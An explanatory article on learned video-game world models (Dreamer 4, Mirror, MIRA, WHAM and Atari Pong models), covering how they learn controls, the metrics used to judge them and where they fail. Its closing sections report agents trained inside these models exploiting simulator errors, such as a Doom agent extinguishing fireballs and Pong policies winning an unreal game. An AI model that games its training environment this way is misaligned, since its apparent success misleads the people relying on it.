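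The task instructions were at least as important. During each test, the researchers gave the agents a fixed sequence of tasks, such as mining 10 logs and then crafting 20 planks, so Dreamer 4 did not have to work out the route to a diamond. Without tasks, the clone built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games.

The policy practised only inside the model but improved in the real game, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about how the game responds to actions. If the model had just continued the players' usual behaviour whatever the policy did, its feedback could not have shown which actions worked better. But the penalty keeps the policy close to what players did, so the improvement doesn't show that the model is accurate for actions they would never take.

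Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside Dreamer 4's world model, using a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks such as building a wall and riding a boat. The player completed 14 of them, compared with five in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that nobody had built. It may have learned to do this from players' habits rather than the game's rules, because people who place a few blocks usually go on to place more. Dreamer 4 avoids this mistake, but items in the inventory sometimes change without reason.

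### How many labelled actions a world model needs

A model can learn a lot about a game from video alone, but what it learns mixes the players' habits with the dynamics:

p(o′ | h) = Σₐ p(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

For example, unlabelled video shows that the view may swing left or right at a fork, and recorded actions show which mouse movement causes each swing. A model that has already learned the possible outcomes from video might therefore need few recorded actions to match them to the controls.

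To test this, Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them different amounts of recorded actions. Each version received 16 seconds of held-out play and generated the next 16 frames from the player's actions. The researchers compared these with the real frames using PSNR, which measures pixel-by-pixel error, and SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark. In the table, 0% is the score of a model trained without actions, and 100% is that of a model trained with all of them.

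| Hours of recorded actions | Where tested | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary held-out play | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | Ordinary held-out play | 85% | 100% |
| All those from the Overworld | The Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment on whether control carries over to new places. Most play happens in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans, but players can also enter the Nether, an underworld of red blocks and lava, and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. The researchers trained a model on video of all three but gave it actions only for the Overworld. It still gained most of the benefit of having actions for all three. The model needed the video of the other places, since an earlier model that had not been trained on video of the Nether generated poor results there.

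This is stronger evidence than a clone's success in play that a model has learned how the game responds to actions, separately from players' habits. The model had no examples linking a key press to its effect in the Nether, but it could combine what it had learned about the controls elsewhere with what it had seen of the Nether.

However, the test covers only 0.8 seconds at a time. In that time, most of the change on the screen probably comes from walking and turning the camera, which work much the same everywhere. The effects of some other actions depend on where the player is. For example, using a bed lets a player sleep in the Overworld but causes an explosion in the Nether or the End. A model could get this wrong with hardly any effect on its average score.

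The test also uses the actions players actually took, so it doesn't show what happens when someone breaks their habits. Hafner and colleagues did not report how well an agent could learn by practising in a model trained with only 100 hours of actions.

More varied recordings would help with some of these questions. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) released 5,525 hours of multiplayer Minecraft from 232 people, with every key press and mouse movement. *GameWAM* (2026) trains on the paid players' recordings but adds clips centred on particular events, and scripted use of the game's menus to cover more of the interface.

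### Planning in video

Another 2026 system uses the same recordings but divides the problem differently. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, introduced Mirror, which first generates the next few frames that a skilled player might see. An inverse dynamics model then works out which action would produce them. In terms of probabilities,

p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ) × p(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ₊₁)

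A clone and a world model together describe this same joint distribution. The video planner on the left can do without recorded actions, and the inverse dynamics model on the right doesn't need information about the player's goal.

When Ryu and colleagues trained the inverse dynamics model on the players' recorded actions, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5% of 128 games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. They take this as support for how they divided the problem, but the two systems differ in other important ways. Mirror's planner has 14 billion parameters and started from a model already trained on other video, while Dreamer 4 has 2 billion and started from scratch. Mirror also uses a separate program that chooses the next subgoal based on the player's inventory and health.

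Ryu and colleagues argue that a world model has to learn how the game works from the scarce recordings that include actions. Hafner and colleagues' results weaken this argument, since their model got most of the benefit from only 100 hours of actions. A policy trained by cloning, however, needs an action label for every step it learns to imitate.

Mirror can also learn without any recorded actions if it can play the game. It generates a plan, guesses an action, adds some random variation and observes what happens. Even if the result differs from the plan, Mirror gains a correct example of an action and its effect. When it gets stuck, the planner keeps proposing the same next step until a random variation produces it. After about 140 hours of play, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of games and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%, but it found no diamonds. Ryu and colleagues say that its mistakes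 often led to situations that human players rarely encounter, from which the planner could not recover.

The inverse dynamics model's own training data also mattered. On ten short tasks, such as climbing a hill or chopping down a tree, Mirror succeeded 42% of the time when the inverse dynamics model had learned from random walks, 64% when it had learned by following plans, and 71% when it had learned from people. The version trained on random walks climbed hills well but never chopped down a tree. Random actions don't reflect players' habits, but they seldom involve attacking the same block for 60 steps in a row.

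Ryu and colleagues' Atari experiments show that copying effects instead of inputs can avoid repeating an expert's useless actions. The planned frames came from an expert network that often pressed the fire button when this produced no extra shots. A clone would learn those presses, but Mirror received only the effects of the expert's actions, so it had no useless presses to copy. It scored 10% more than the expert in Assault, where firing too often overheats the gun, and 25% more in Zaxxon, where the player has to release the button before firing again.

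## Rocket League: a simulator learned from bot matches

MIRA, which General Intuition, the French laboratory Kyutai and Epic Games released in July 2026, simulates two-against-two Rocket League matches in real time. Up to four people can drive in it, each with their own view, and a neural network generates everything they see. Dreamer 4 predicts how Minecraft responds to one player, but MIRA has to link each change on the screen to the key press that caused it while four players act at once.

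A separate copy of Nexto, the strongest publicly available Rocket League bot, drove each car in the training matches. Nexto learned by playing against itself. It reads the positions and speeds of the ball and cars directly from the game and chooses its controls 15 times a second. Hu and colleagues translated these choices into nine keys, which steer, accelerate, reverse, jump, slide, roll the car in the air and fire its rocket boost. They trained the simulator on 82,983 matches in three arenas, totaling about 10,000 hours, or 40,000 if each player's video counts separately. The public version of the dataset, Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, has 15,769 training matches, about a fifth as many.

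### From key presses to four views

Predicting every pixel would be too slow, so MIRA predicts a compressed version of the video. Each player's view is 512 by 288 pixels. The compression replaces every two frames with a grid of 16 by 9 cells, each holding 32 numbers, which leaves 192 times fewer numbers to predict.

MIRA's 5-billion-parameter network then generates each tenth of a second of play in five steps:

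1. Combine the keys that the four players are pressing into one list of numbers.
2. Fill the next compressed frame of all four views with random noise.
3. Remove the noise in a few steps, using the key presses and the last two seconds of compressed frames.
4. Convert the result into two ordinary video frames for each player.
5. Add the new compressed frame to the history and drop the oldest one.

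This takes about 70 milliseconds on a single graphics processor, so the video keeps up with the players.

The network trains on four-second clips, learning to remove noise from the compressed frames as Dreamer 4 does. The researchers give each frame its own amount of noise, so the network also learns to continue from an imperfect history. To see how much this helps, they trained a smaller model on clean histories and compared the two using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated frames are from those of real ones (lower is better). After four seconds of generated play, the FID was 32.5 with clean histories and 10.7 with noisy ones. Over five minutes, the gap grew to about a factor of ten.

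Some of what MIRA has learned comes from outside the recorded matches, because its compression uses DINOv3, an image network already trained on a large collection of other pictures. When Hu and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with a network trained from scratch on Rocket League, the compressed frames decoded into sharper images, but the world model built on them was worse, with an FID of 22.5. They suggest that DINOv3 gives similar situations similar codes, so a slightly wrong prediction still describes a plausible scene.

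The network stacks the four compressed views into one tall grid, always in the same order, so that it can match each player's controls to the right view. It can compare any cell with any other, so it can place a car consistently in all the views that should show it. Each player's keys pass through a separate small network, and MIRA joins the results in the same order as the views, then feeds the combined list to every cell. The network has to learn from the matches that Player 2's left turn should swing Player 2's camera but only move a small car in Player 3's view.

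The extra views also help the model keep track of off-screen cars. In a version with only one player's view and controls, a car that stayed off-screen for too long was often gone when the camera turned back, and cars sometimes merged into the ball. The four-player model largely avoids losing cars because another player's view may still show them, and the researchers never saw cars merge into the ball in that model.

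When training was limited to 1.6 million four-second views, a four-player model trained on all four views from the start produced very poor video, while models that began with single views did much better. The released model therefore trained for 30,000 steps on single views and then 100,000 steps on all four.

### Driving a car whose keys are hidden

During training, MIRA hides each player's keys with a probability of 10%, replacing them with a marker that means "unknown". This marker is different from the input for a player who is pressing nothing. If Player 4's keys are hidden, the best prediction of the next frame o′ is

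p(o′ | h, a¹, a², a³) = Σ p(a⁴ | h, a¹, a², a³) · p(o′ | h, a¹, a², a³, a⁴)

where h is the history, aⁱ is what player i presses, and the sum runs over everything Player 4 might press. As with Minecraft video without recorded actions, this mixes the player's habits with the dynamics, so to predict the frame well, the network has to learn how Nexto would drive.

Suppose Nexto turns left 80% of the time in some situation and right the other 20%. MIRA should then generate a left turn in about 80% of its attempts and a right turn in the rest. Like NitroGen, it can produce one of the two turns instead of averaging them. In the demo, this lets MIRA drive any car that no person is controlling.

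Hu and colleagues say that the model "emulates a theory of mind" for these players. In psychology, theory of mind means attributing beliefs, wants and intentions to others. In a common test, a child watches one person move a toy while another is away. The child passes by expecting the absent person to look for the toy where that person last saw it. To do this, the child has to distinguish where the toy is from where the other person thinks it is.

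MIRA's training matches can't provide that test, because Nexto reads the true state of the game and is never mistaken about where the ball is. All four cars also follow the same policy, so the network can predict any of them by learning that policy. MIRA handles a hidden car by behaviour cloning, but outputs video instead of key presses. Hu and colleagues call this "a limited form of agent modeling" when describing their method, and that description fits the evidence better.

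The result is still notable because Nexto chooses from exact positions and speeds, while MIRA has only images. But the claim that MIRA recovers the bot's complex decisions is based on watching its cars move around and contest the ball. Hu and colleagues don't report how often a car whose keys are hidden does what Nexto would have done, or how well it plays. They could measure either, for instance by hiding one car's keys at the start of a recorded clip and comparing the movements MIRA generates for it with the real ones.

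### Measuring whether the model follows commands

A simulator is of little use if its matches look convincing but don't respond to the controls. To measure this response, Hu and colleagues trained a detector on real video to tell which of the nine keys a player pressed during each 0.4-second window. They scored the detector by average precision (AP). For each key, they ranked all the windows by the detector's confidence that the player pressed it. AP is higher when the true presses are nearer the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On real matches the detector averaged 0.84 across the nine keys.

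They then have the world model generate video from a recorded player's key presses and run the detector on it. They also run it on the original clip after compressing and decompressing it. For each key a, the action recoverability ratio (ARR) is

ARR(a) = AP(generated) / AP(reconstructed)

Dividing by the AP on the reconstructed clips accounts for mistakes the detector would make anyway and for detail lost in compression. If the detector's AP for boosting is 0.80 on the reconstructed clips and 0.76 on the generated ones, the ARR for boosting is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. The overall score is the average over the nine keys.

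This ratio can overstate how well a model follows commands. The keys come from the same match as the opening frames, so they are the ones Nexto pressed in that situation. A model that ignored the keys and predicted Nexto's next actions could match many of them, and the detector would count those matches as commands followed.

Hu and colleagues gave the model the opening of one clip and the key presses from another, so the scene no longer predicted the commands. People then judged which generated video followed the commands more faithfully. Across the models with both kinds of score, ARR and the human preferences had a correlation of 0.84, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. So models that score well on ARR also tend to follow commands that the scene doesn't predict.

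The comparison included some very poor models, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Two of the models Hu and colleagues tested predicted pixels directly and had ARRs of 0.61 and 0.49, compared with 0.91 for the version that predicts compressed frames. The swapped commands also still came from Nexto, so they had its usual rhythm and key combinations. The agreement supports using ARR to rank models, but doesn't show how any of them would handle commands Nexto would never give.

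### Image quality levels off before control does

FID stopped improving fairly early in training, while ARR kept rising for every key. The network first learned to draw realistic frames and then spent most of its training learning what the controls do.

The amount of data had a similar effect. Hu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter, single-player model on different amounts of video, always for 100,000 steps. With less than about 50 hours, both image quality and control collapsed. Beyond that, more video barely changed the FID but kept raising the ARR.

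This is partly because FID compares the look of a large set of frames, and a car that turns left when the player pressed right looks just as real as one that turns right. So a good FID is weak evidence that a model has learned how the game responds. For example, of the two pixel-based models, the one with the better FID had the lower ARR.

The training itself may also be a cause. Nexto plays so consistently that the recent frames often show what it will press, so a network can predict almost as well without relying on the keys. Pixels2Play had a similar problem, because the model could predict most key presses from its own past actions without using the screen.

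The data experiment covers only a small part of the recordings, so it gives no direct evidence of what the rest contributed to the released model. In 100,000 steps the model trains on 1.6 million four-second clips, or just under 1,800 hours, so it can't benefit from more than about 2,000 hours of different video. That is less than 5% of the total when each player's view counts separately. The models with less data also trained on each clip more often, up to 18 times with 100 hours, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of new clips from the harm of repeating old ones.

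Hu and colleagues also found that the model follows common keys more faithfully than rare ones. Across the nine keys, the correlation between ARR and frequency in the training data was 0.82. The most common keys scored close to 1, while those for reversing and rolling in the air scored worst.

Some of this pattern comes from how AP works, because a detector that ranks windows at random gets an AP roughly equal to the share of windows in which the player pressed the key. The table shows how large this effect is, using the detector's scores on real video instead of reconstructed clips. I calculated the last two columns for two hypothetical models, one that ignores the keys and one that closes 90% of the gap between random ranking and the detector's usual score.

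| Key | Windows with the key pressed | AP on real video | ARR if the model ignores the key | ARR if it closes 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 82.6% | 0.965 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Boost | 34.5% | 0.831 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Roll right in the air | 18.7% | 0.756 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Even a model that followed every key equally well would therefore seem to follow the common ones better. Frequency probably has a smaller effect than the correlation suggests, and a score measured against random ranking would give a fairer comparison.

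The same caution applies to a finding from the company Alakazam, which built its own billion-parameter version of MIRA and sped it up by cutting the noise-removal steps from eight to two. According to Alakazam's *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD*, the faster model's images were as good as before, but control of rare actions such as air rolls got worse before control of common ones did, and the average score did not show this. Alakazam describes the model's output as "plausible continuations rather than exact physics".

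### Locating the ball

Hu and colleagues used the recorded positions to test whether larger models represent the state of the match more accurately. They trained five four-player models on the same data and fitted a linear probe to each model's activations. The probes' average error in the ball's position fell from 2,130 game units with 100 million parameters to 1,448 with 5 billion. The largest drop came between the models with 100 million and 300 million parameters.

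One game unit is a centimetre, so the error fell from about 21 metres to 14.5 metres. The pitch is 82 metres wide and 102 metres long. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere on the ground, someone who always guessed the centre spot would be wrong by 35 metres on average. The largest model's probe is much better, but its typical error is still about eight times the width of the ball.

That is too inaccurate to predict whether a car will hit the ball, yet MIRA usually shows such collisions convincingly. The network must hold more precise information than this probe recovers. It may store the position in a form that a linear probe can't read, as Othello-GPT did with black and white discs. Or it may track where the ball appears in each view without computing its position on the pitch, which would be enough to draw the next frame.

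The trend with model size is more informative than the error itself, but it doesn't show that larger models predict motion better. A network could locate the ball precisely in the current frame and still be wrong about where it goes next. Hu and colleagues also apply a more flexible probe to generated matches and overlay its estimates on the video. They say the estimated positions track the true ones, but they give an example rather than an average error.

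### Commands the bots never gave

The best evidence that MIRA has learned how the game responds would come from testing it with commands unlike Nexto's. Hu and colleagues discuss several cases, but most of the evidence comes from people watching or playing the demo.

| What MIRA does | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Follows Nexto's recorded key presses | Measured with ARR and human ratings, on single-player models |
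| Keeps its image quality for five minutes | Measured |
| Runs for hours without collapsing | Observed |
| Keeps motionless cars still | Observed |
| Responds properly to people, who press keys more slowly | Observed |
| Boosts and jumps without being told to | Counted during about 40 minutes of human play |
| Lets an untouched ball roll away | Observed |

If all four players press nothing, the cars stay where they are. Hu and colleagues consider this strong evidence of generalisation because, they say, the data never shows all the cars motionless. However, they kept the countdowns before each kickoff, when the cars wait in their starting positions. MIRA's training data therefore includes many scenes of motionless cars, though only brief ones with a countdown on the screen. Cars that stay put in the middle of a match are still some evidence of generalisation, but the situation is less new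 than Hu and colleagues imply.

MIRA also stays responsive when people drive, though Hu and colleagues report this only from the demo. They compared Nexto with about 5,000 hours of human play from Medal and found that Nexto performs around 390 actions a minute with little variation, while people usually perform fewer than 350 and sometimes almost none. People's individual key presses may still be similar to those in MIRA's training data, even if their timing is not.

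Cars stay still when no keys are pressed, but the ball tends to pick up speed and roll towards a goal if nobody touches it for a while. In the recordings, four bots chased the ball, so it seldom stayed at rest for long, and the model learned that balls keep moving. The cars may behave differently because each has its own commands, and "no keys pressed" is good evidence that a car won't accelerate. The ball has no commands, so the model has to predict its movement from what usually happens.

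The cars also sometimes follow Nexto's habits instead of the player's inputs. In about 40 minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted around 80 boosts and 30 jumps that the player had not asked for. At the rate in the recordings, Nexto would have been boosting in about 2,000 of the 6,000 windows in 40 minutes, so MIRA usually follows the player's choice not to boost.

MIRA sometimes makes a car boost when the player hasn't pressed the boost key. This is clearest at kickoff, where the bots almost always boost towards the ball, so the network can usually predict a boost without reading the key. If Nexto boosted at 98% of kickoffs, reading the key could lower the average loss there by at most 0.10, compared with 0.69 if it boosted at half of them. Training on kickoffs therefore does little to make the network use the key. The rest of the match has plenty of examples of cars boosting and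 not boosting. A general rule for what the boost key does would also work at kickoff, but the uncommanded boosts suggest that MIRA doesn't reliably apply one there.

Other mistakes probably come from MIRA's two-second memory. After a goal, the game shows a replay, but MIRA's replay never matches the goal just scored. The match clock also drifts. In one five-second stretch it read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. The model still displays the usual warning when its clock reaches 30 seconds, so it has learned that the two go together even though its clock is inaccurate.

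Hu and colleagues also describe how the model recovers from errors. If a player does something the bots never do, such as sitting still inside a goal, one of the four views occasionally dissolves into noise and then matches the others again. In an example where they caused this deliberately, the views came back into agreement during a goal replay and then a new kickoff. This recovery keeps the video stable, but the model isn't necessarily following the rules of the match, because in the real game a replay and a kickoff would follow only if someone had scored.

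The data for a much better test already exists. During the last five days of recording, the researchers made some cars stop following Nexto for parts of a match and press either nothing or random keys. At least one car did this in 16,425 matches, which last about 2,460 hours in total. The researchers left all of these matches out of training. Someone could give MIRA the random key presses and compare the cars and ball it generates with the recorded ones. Training on some of these matches would also provide the random exceptions needed to distinguish what a key press causes from what merely happens alongside it, and might reduce the uncommanded boosts.

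### Learning from human matches

Microsoft's WHAM is a similar model that learned from human play. Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues (2025), in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, trained it on 60,986 matches of Bleeding Edge, a combat game with four players on each side. The recordings contain over seven years of play if each player's time is counted separately. The researchers wanted a tool to help game designers try out ideas, so they cared about variety as well as accuracy.

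WHAM has 1.6 billion parameters and a memory of one second. It takes only one player's controls as input, so it has to predict what the other seven players will do, as MIRA does for cars whose key presses are hidden. Unlike MIRA, it also predicts that player's next button presses, so researchers can directly check the policy it has learned.

Kanervisto and colleagues had WHAM continue play from 1,024 recorded openings and compared its actions with those of the human players. By the end of training, the two sets of actions differed only slightly more than two random samples of human actions did. This comparison covers only the overall mix of actions, so a model that pressed buttons in the right proportions but at the wrong moments could still do well.

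Kanervisto and colleagues tested the other half of WHAM, which generates video, by giving it one second of real play and the player's button presses for the next ten seconds. With more training and larger networks, its video became more like the real recordings, as measured by an automatic score. For one of the smaller versions, two people also checked whether the character responded to the controls, climbed stairs properly and stopped at walls. Their ratings improved along with the automatic score. This is compatible with the MIRA result, in which control kept improving after the images had stopped improving, because WHAM's score compares short clips instead of single frames and Kanervisto and colleagues weren't testing which ability levels off first.

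Kanervisto and colleagues' most distinctive test of WHAM used situations that weren't in the recordings. They pasted an object or character into a few frames, had WHAM generate the next second with no buttons pressed, and checked whether the addition was still there.

| Added to the scene | Still present after editing one frame | Still present after editing five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Power cell (an item in the game) | 58% | 86% |
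| Another player | 45% | 85% |
| Jump pad | 58% | 98% |

In one example, an added opponent began attacking the player. In another, a jump pad stayed in a part of the map where the real game never has one. Adding these objects is a little like editing the board inside Othello-GPT, except that the change is to the input. The examples show that WHAM doesn't just replay what it has seen at each location. But the researchers chose scenes in which little else was happening, and the percentages measure only whether an object stayed on the screen, so a jump pad that didn't launch anyone would still count as a success.

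People play in more varied ways than copies of one bot, so WHAM's data should make it easier to separate a player's habits from the effects of the controls. The published results don't show whether it did. Kanervisto and colleagues didn't count uncommanded actions, which Hu and colleagues did. They also removed inactive players from the recordings, so WHAM's training data may include few examples of what happens when someone does nothing. The two models differ in game, size, memory and design, so comparing them directly would be a poor test of how human and bot data differ. Training two copies of the same model, one on Nexto's matches and one on human Rocket League matches, would be more useful.

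### Changing the player in Pong

Pong is so simple that mistakes in a learned simulator are obvious. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined five agents that each learn a world model and practise inside it. One is DreamerV3, also called Dreamer 3, which found diamonds in Minecraft. The agents collect their own data as they learn instead of starting from recordings of a demonstrator. Four of the five became very good at Pong.

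The researchers then froze each world model and connected it to a different player, a policy that someone else had trained in the real game. Each model had produced consistent video with its original player, but all five made obvious mistakes with the new one. The table gives an example for each model, although several kinds of mistake occurred in more than one.

In a second test, the researchers trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and then had it play real Pong. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's.

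| World model | Example of a mistake | Original agent's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | The player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | The ball and paddle interact incorrectly | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | The ball reverses for no reason | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | The paddle ignores commands | 18.7 | −21.0 |

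The new policies had learned to win a game that differed from Pong. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the drops are very large. They repeated the second test with four of the models on 26 Atari games. For two of the models, the new policies did worse than the original agents in 22 games. For a third they did worse in 23, and for STORM in all 26.

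One explanation is that the original agents never needed a reliable simulator. An agent that keeps playing the real game can correct its world model as its play changes, so the model only has to be accurate for play similar to the agent's current play. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the world models partway through training while the agents continued to practise. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then did worse and TWISTER slightly worse, but Simulus was unaffected and STORM showed no clear pattern. This seems to be only part of the reason.

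The ball also takes up very few pixels, so a model can lose it with little effect on its average image error. Lu and colleagues retrained the five models on a fixed recording of 100,000 steps of play, with an extra penalty for drawing the ball wrongly. For every model except STORM, new policies trained on the generated images then scored 6 to 12 points more in the real game. STORM's main problem was that it ignored commands. The best average score was still only −1.0. Like MIRA's FID, average image error treats the whole picture alike and can miss the details that decide the game.

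Training a policy inside a model is an especially demanding test of the model because training reinforces any behaviour that earns points, including behaviour that exploits the model's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* describes an early example by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose agent learned to play Doom inside a world model. It was supposed to dodge fireballs but learned to move in ways that put them out, which is impossible in the real game. Dreamer 4 limited this problem by penalising its policy for departing from what human players did.

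The Pong models had at most about 220 million parameters and learned from far less play than MIRA did, so MIRA may well be more reliable. But most measurements of MIRA use Nexto's own key presses, which is similar to testing the Pong models with their original players. Hu and colleagues want people to be able to train agents in models like MIRA, but they haven't yet reported training one this way and testing it in the real Rocket League. An agent free to depart from Nexto's style would soon discover whether it could score in MIRA by waiting for an untouched ball to roll into the goal.
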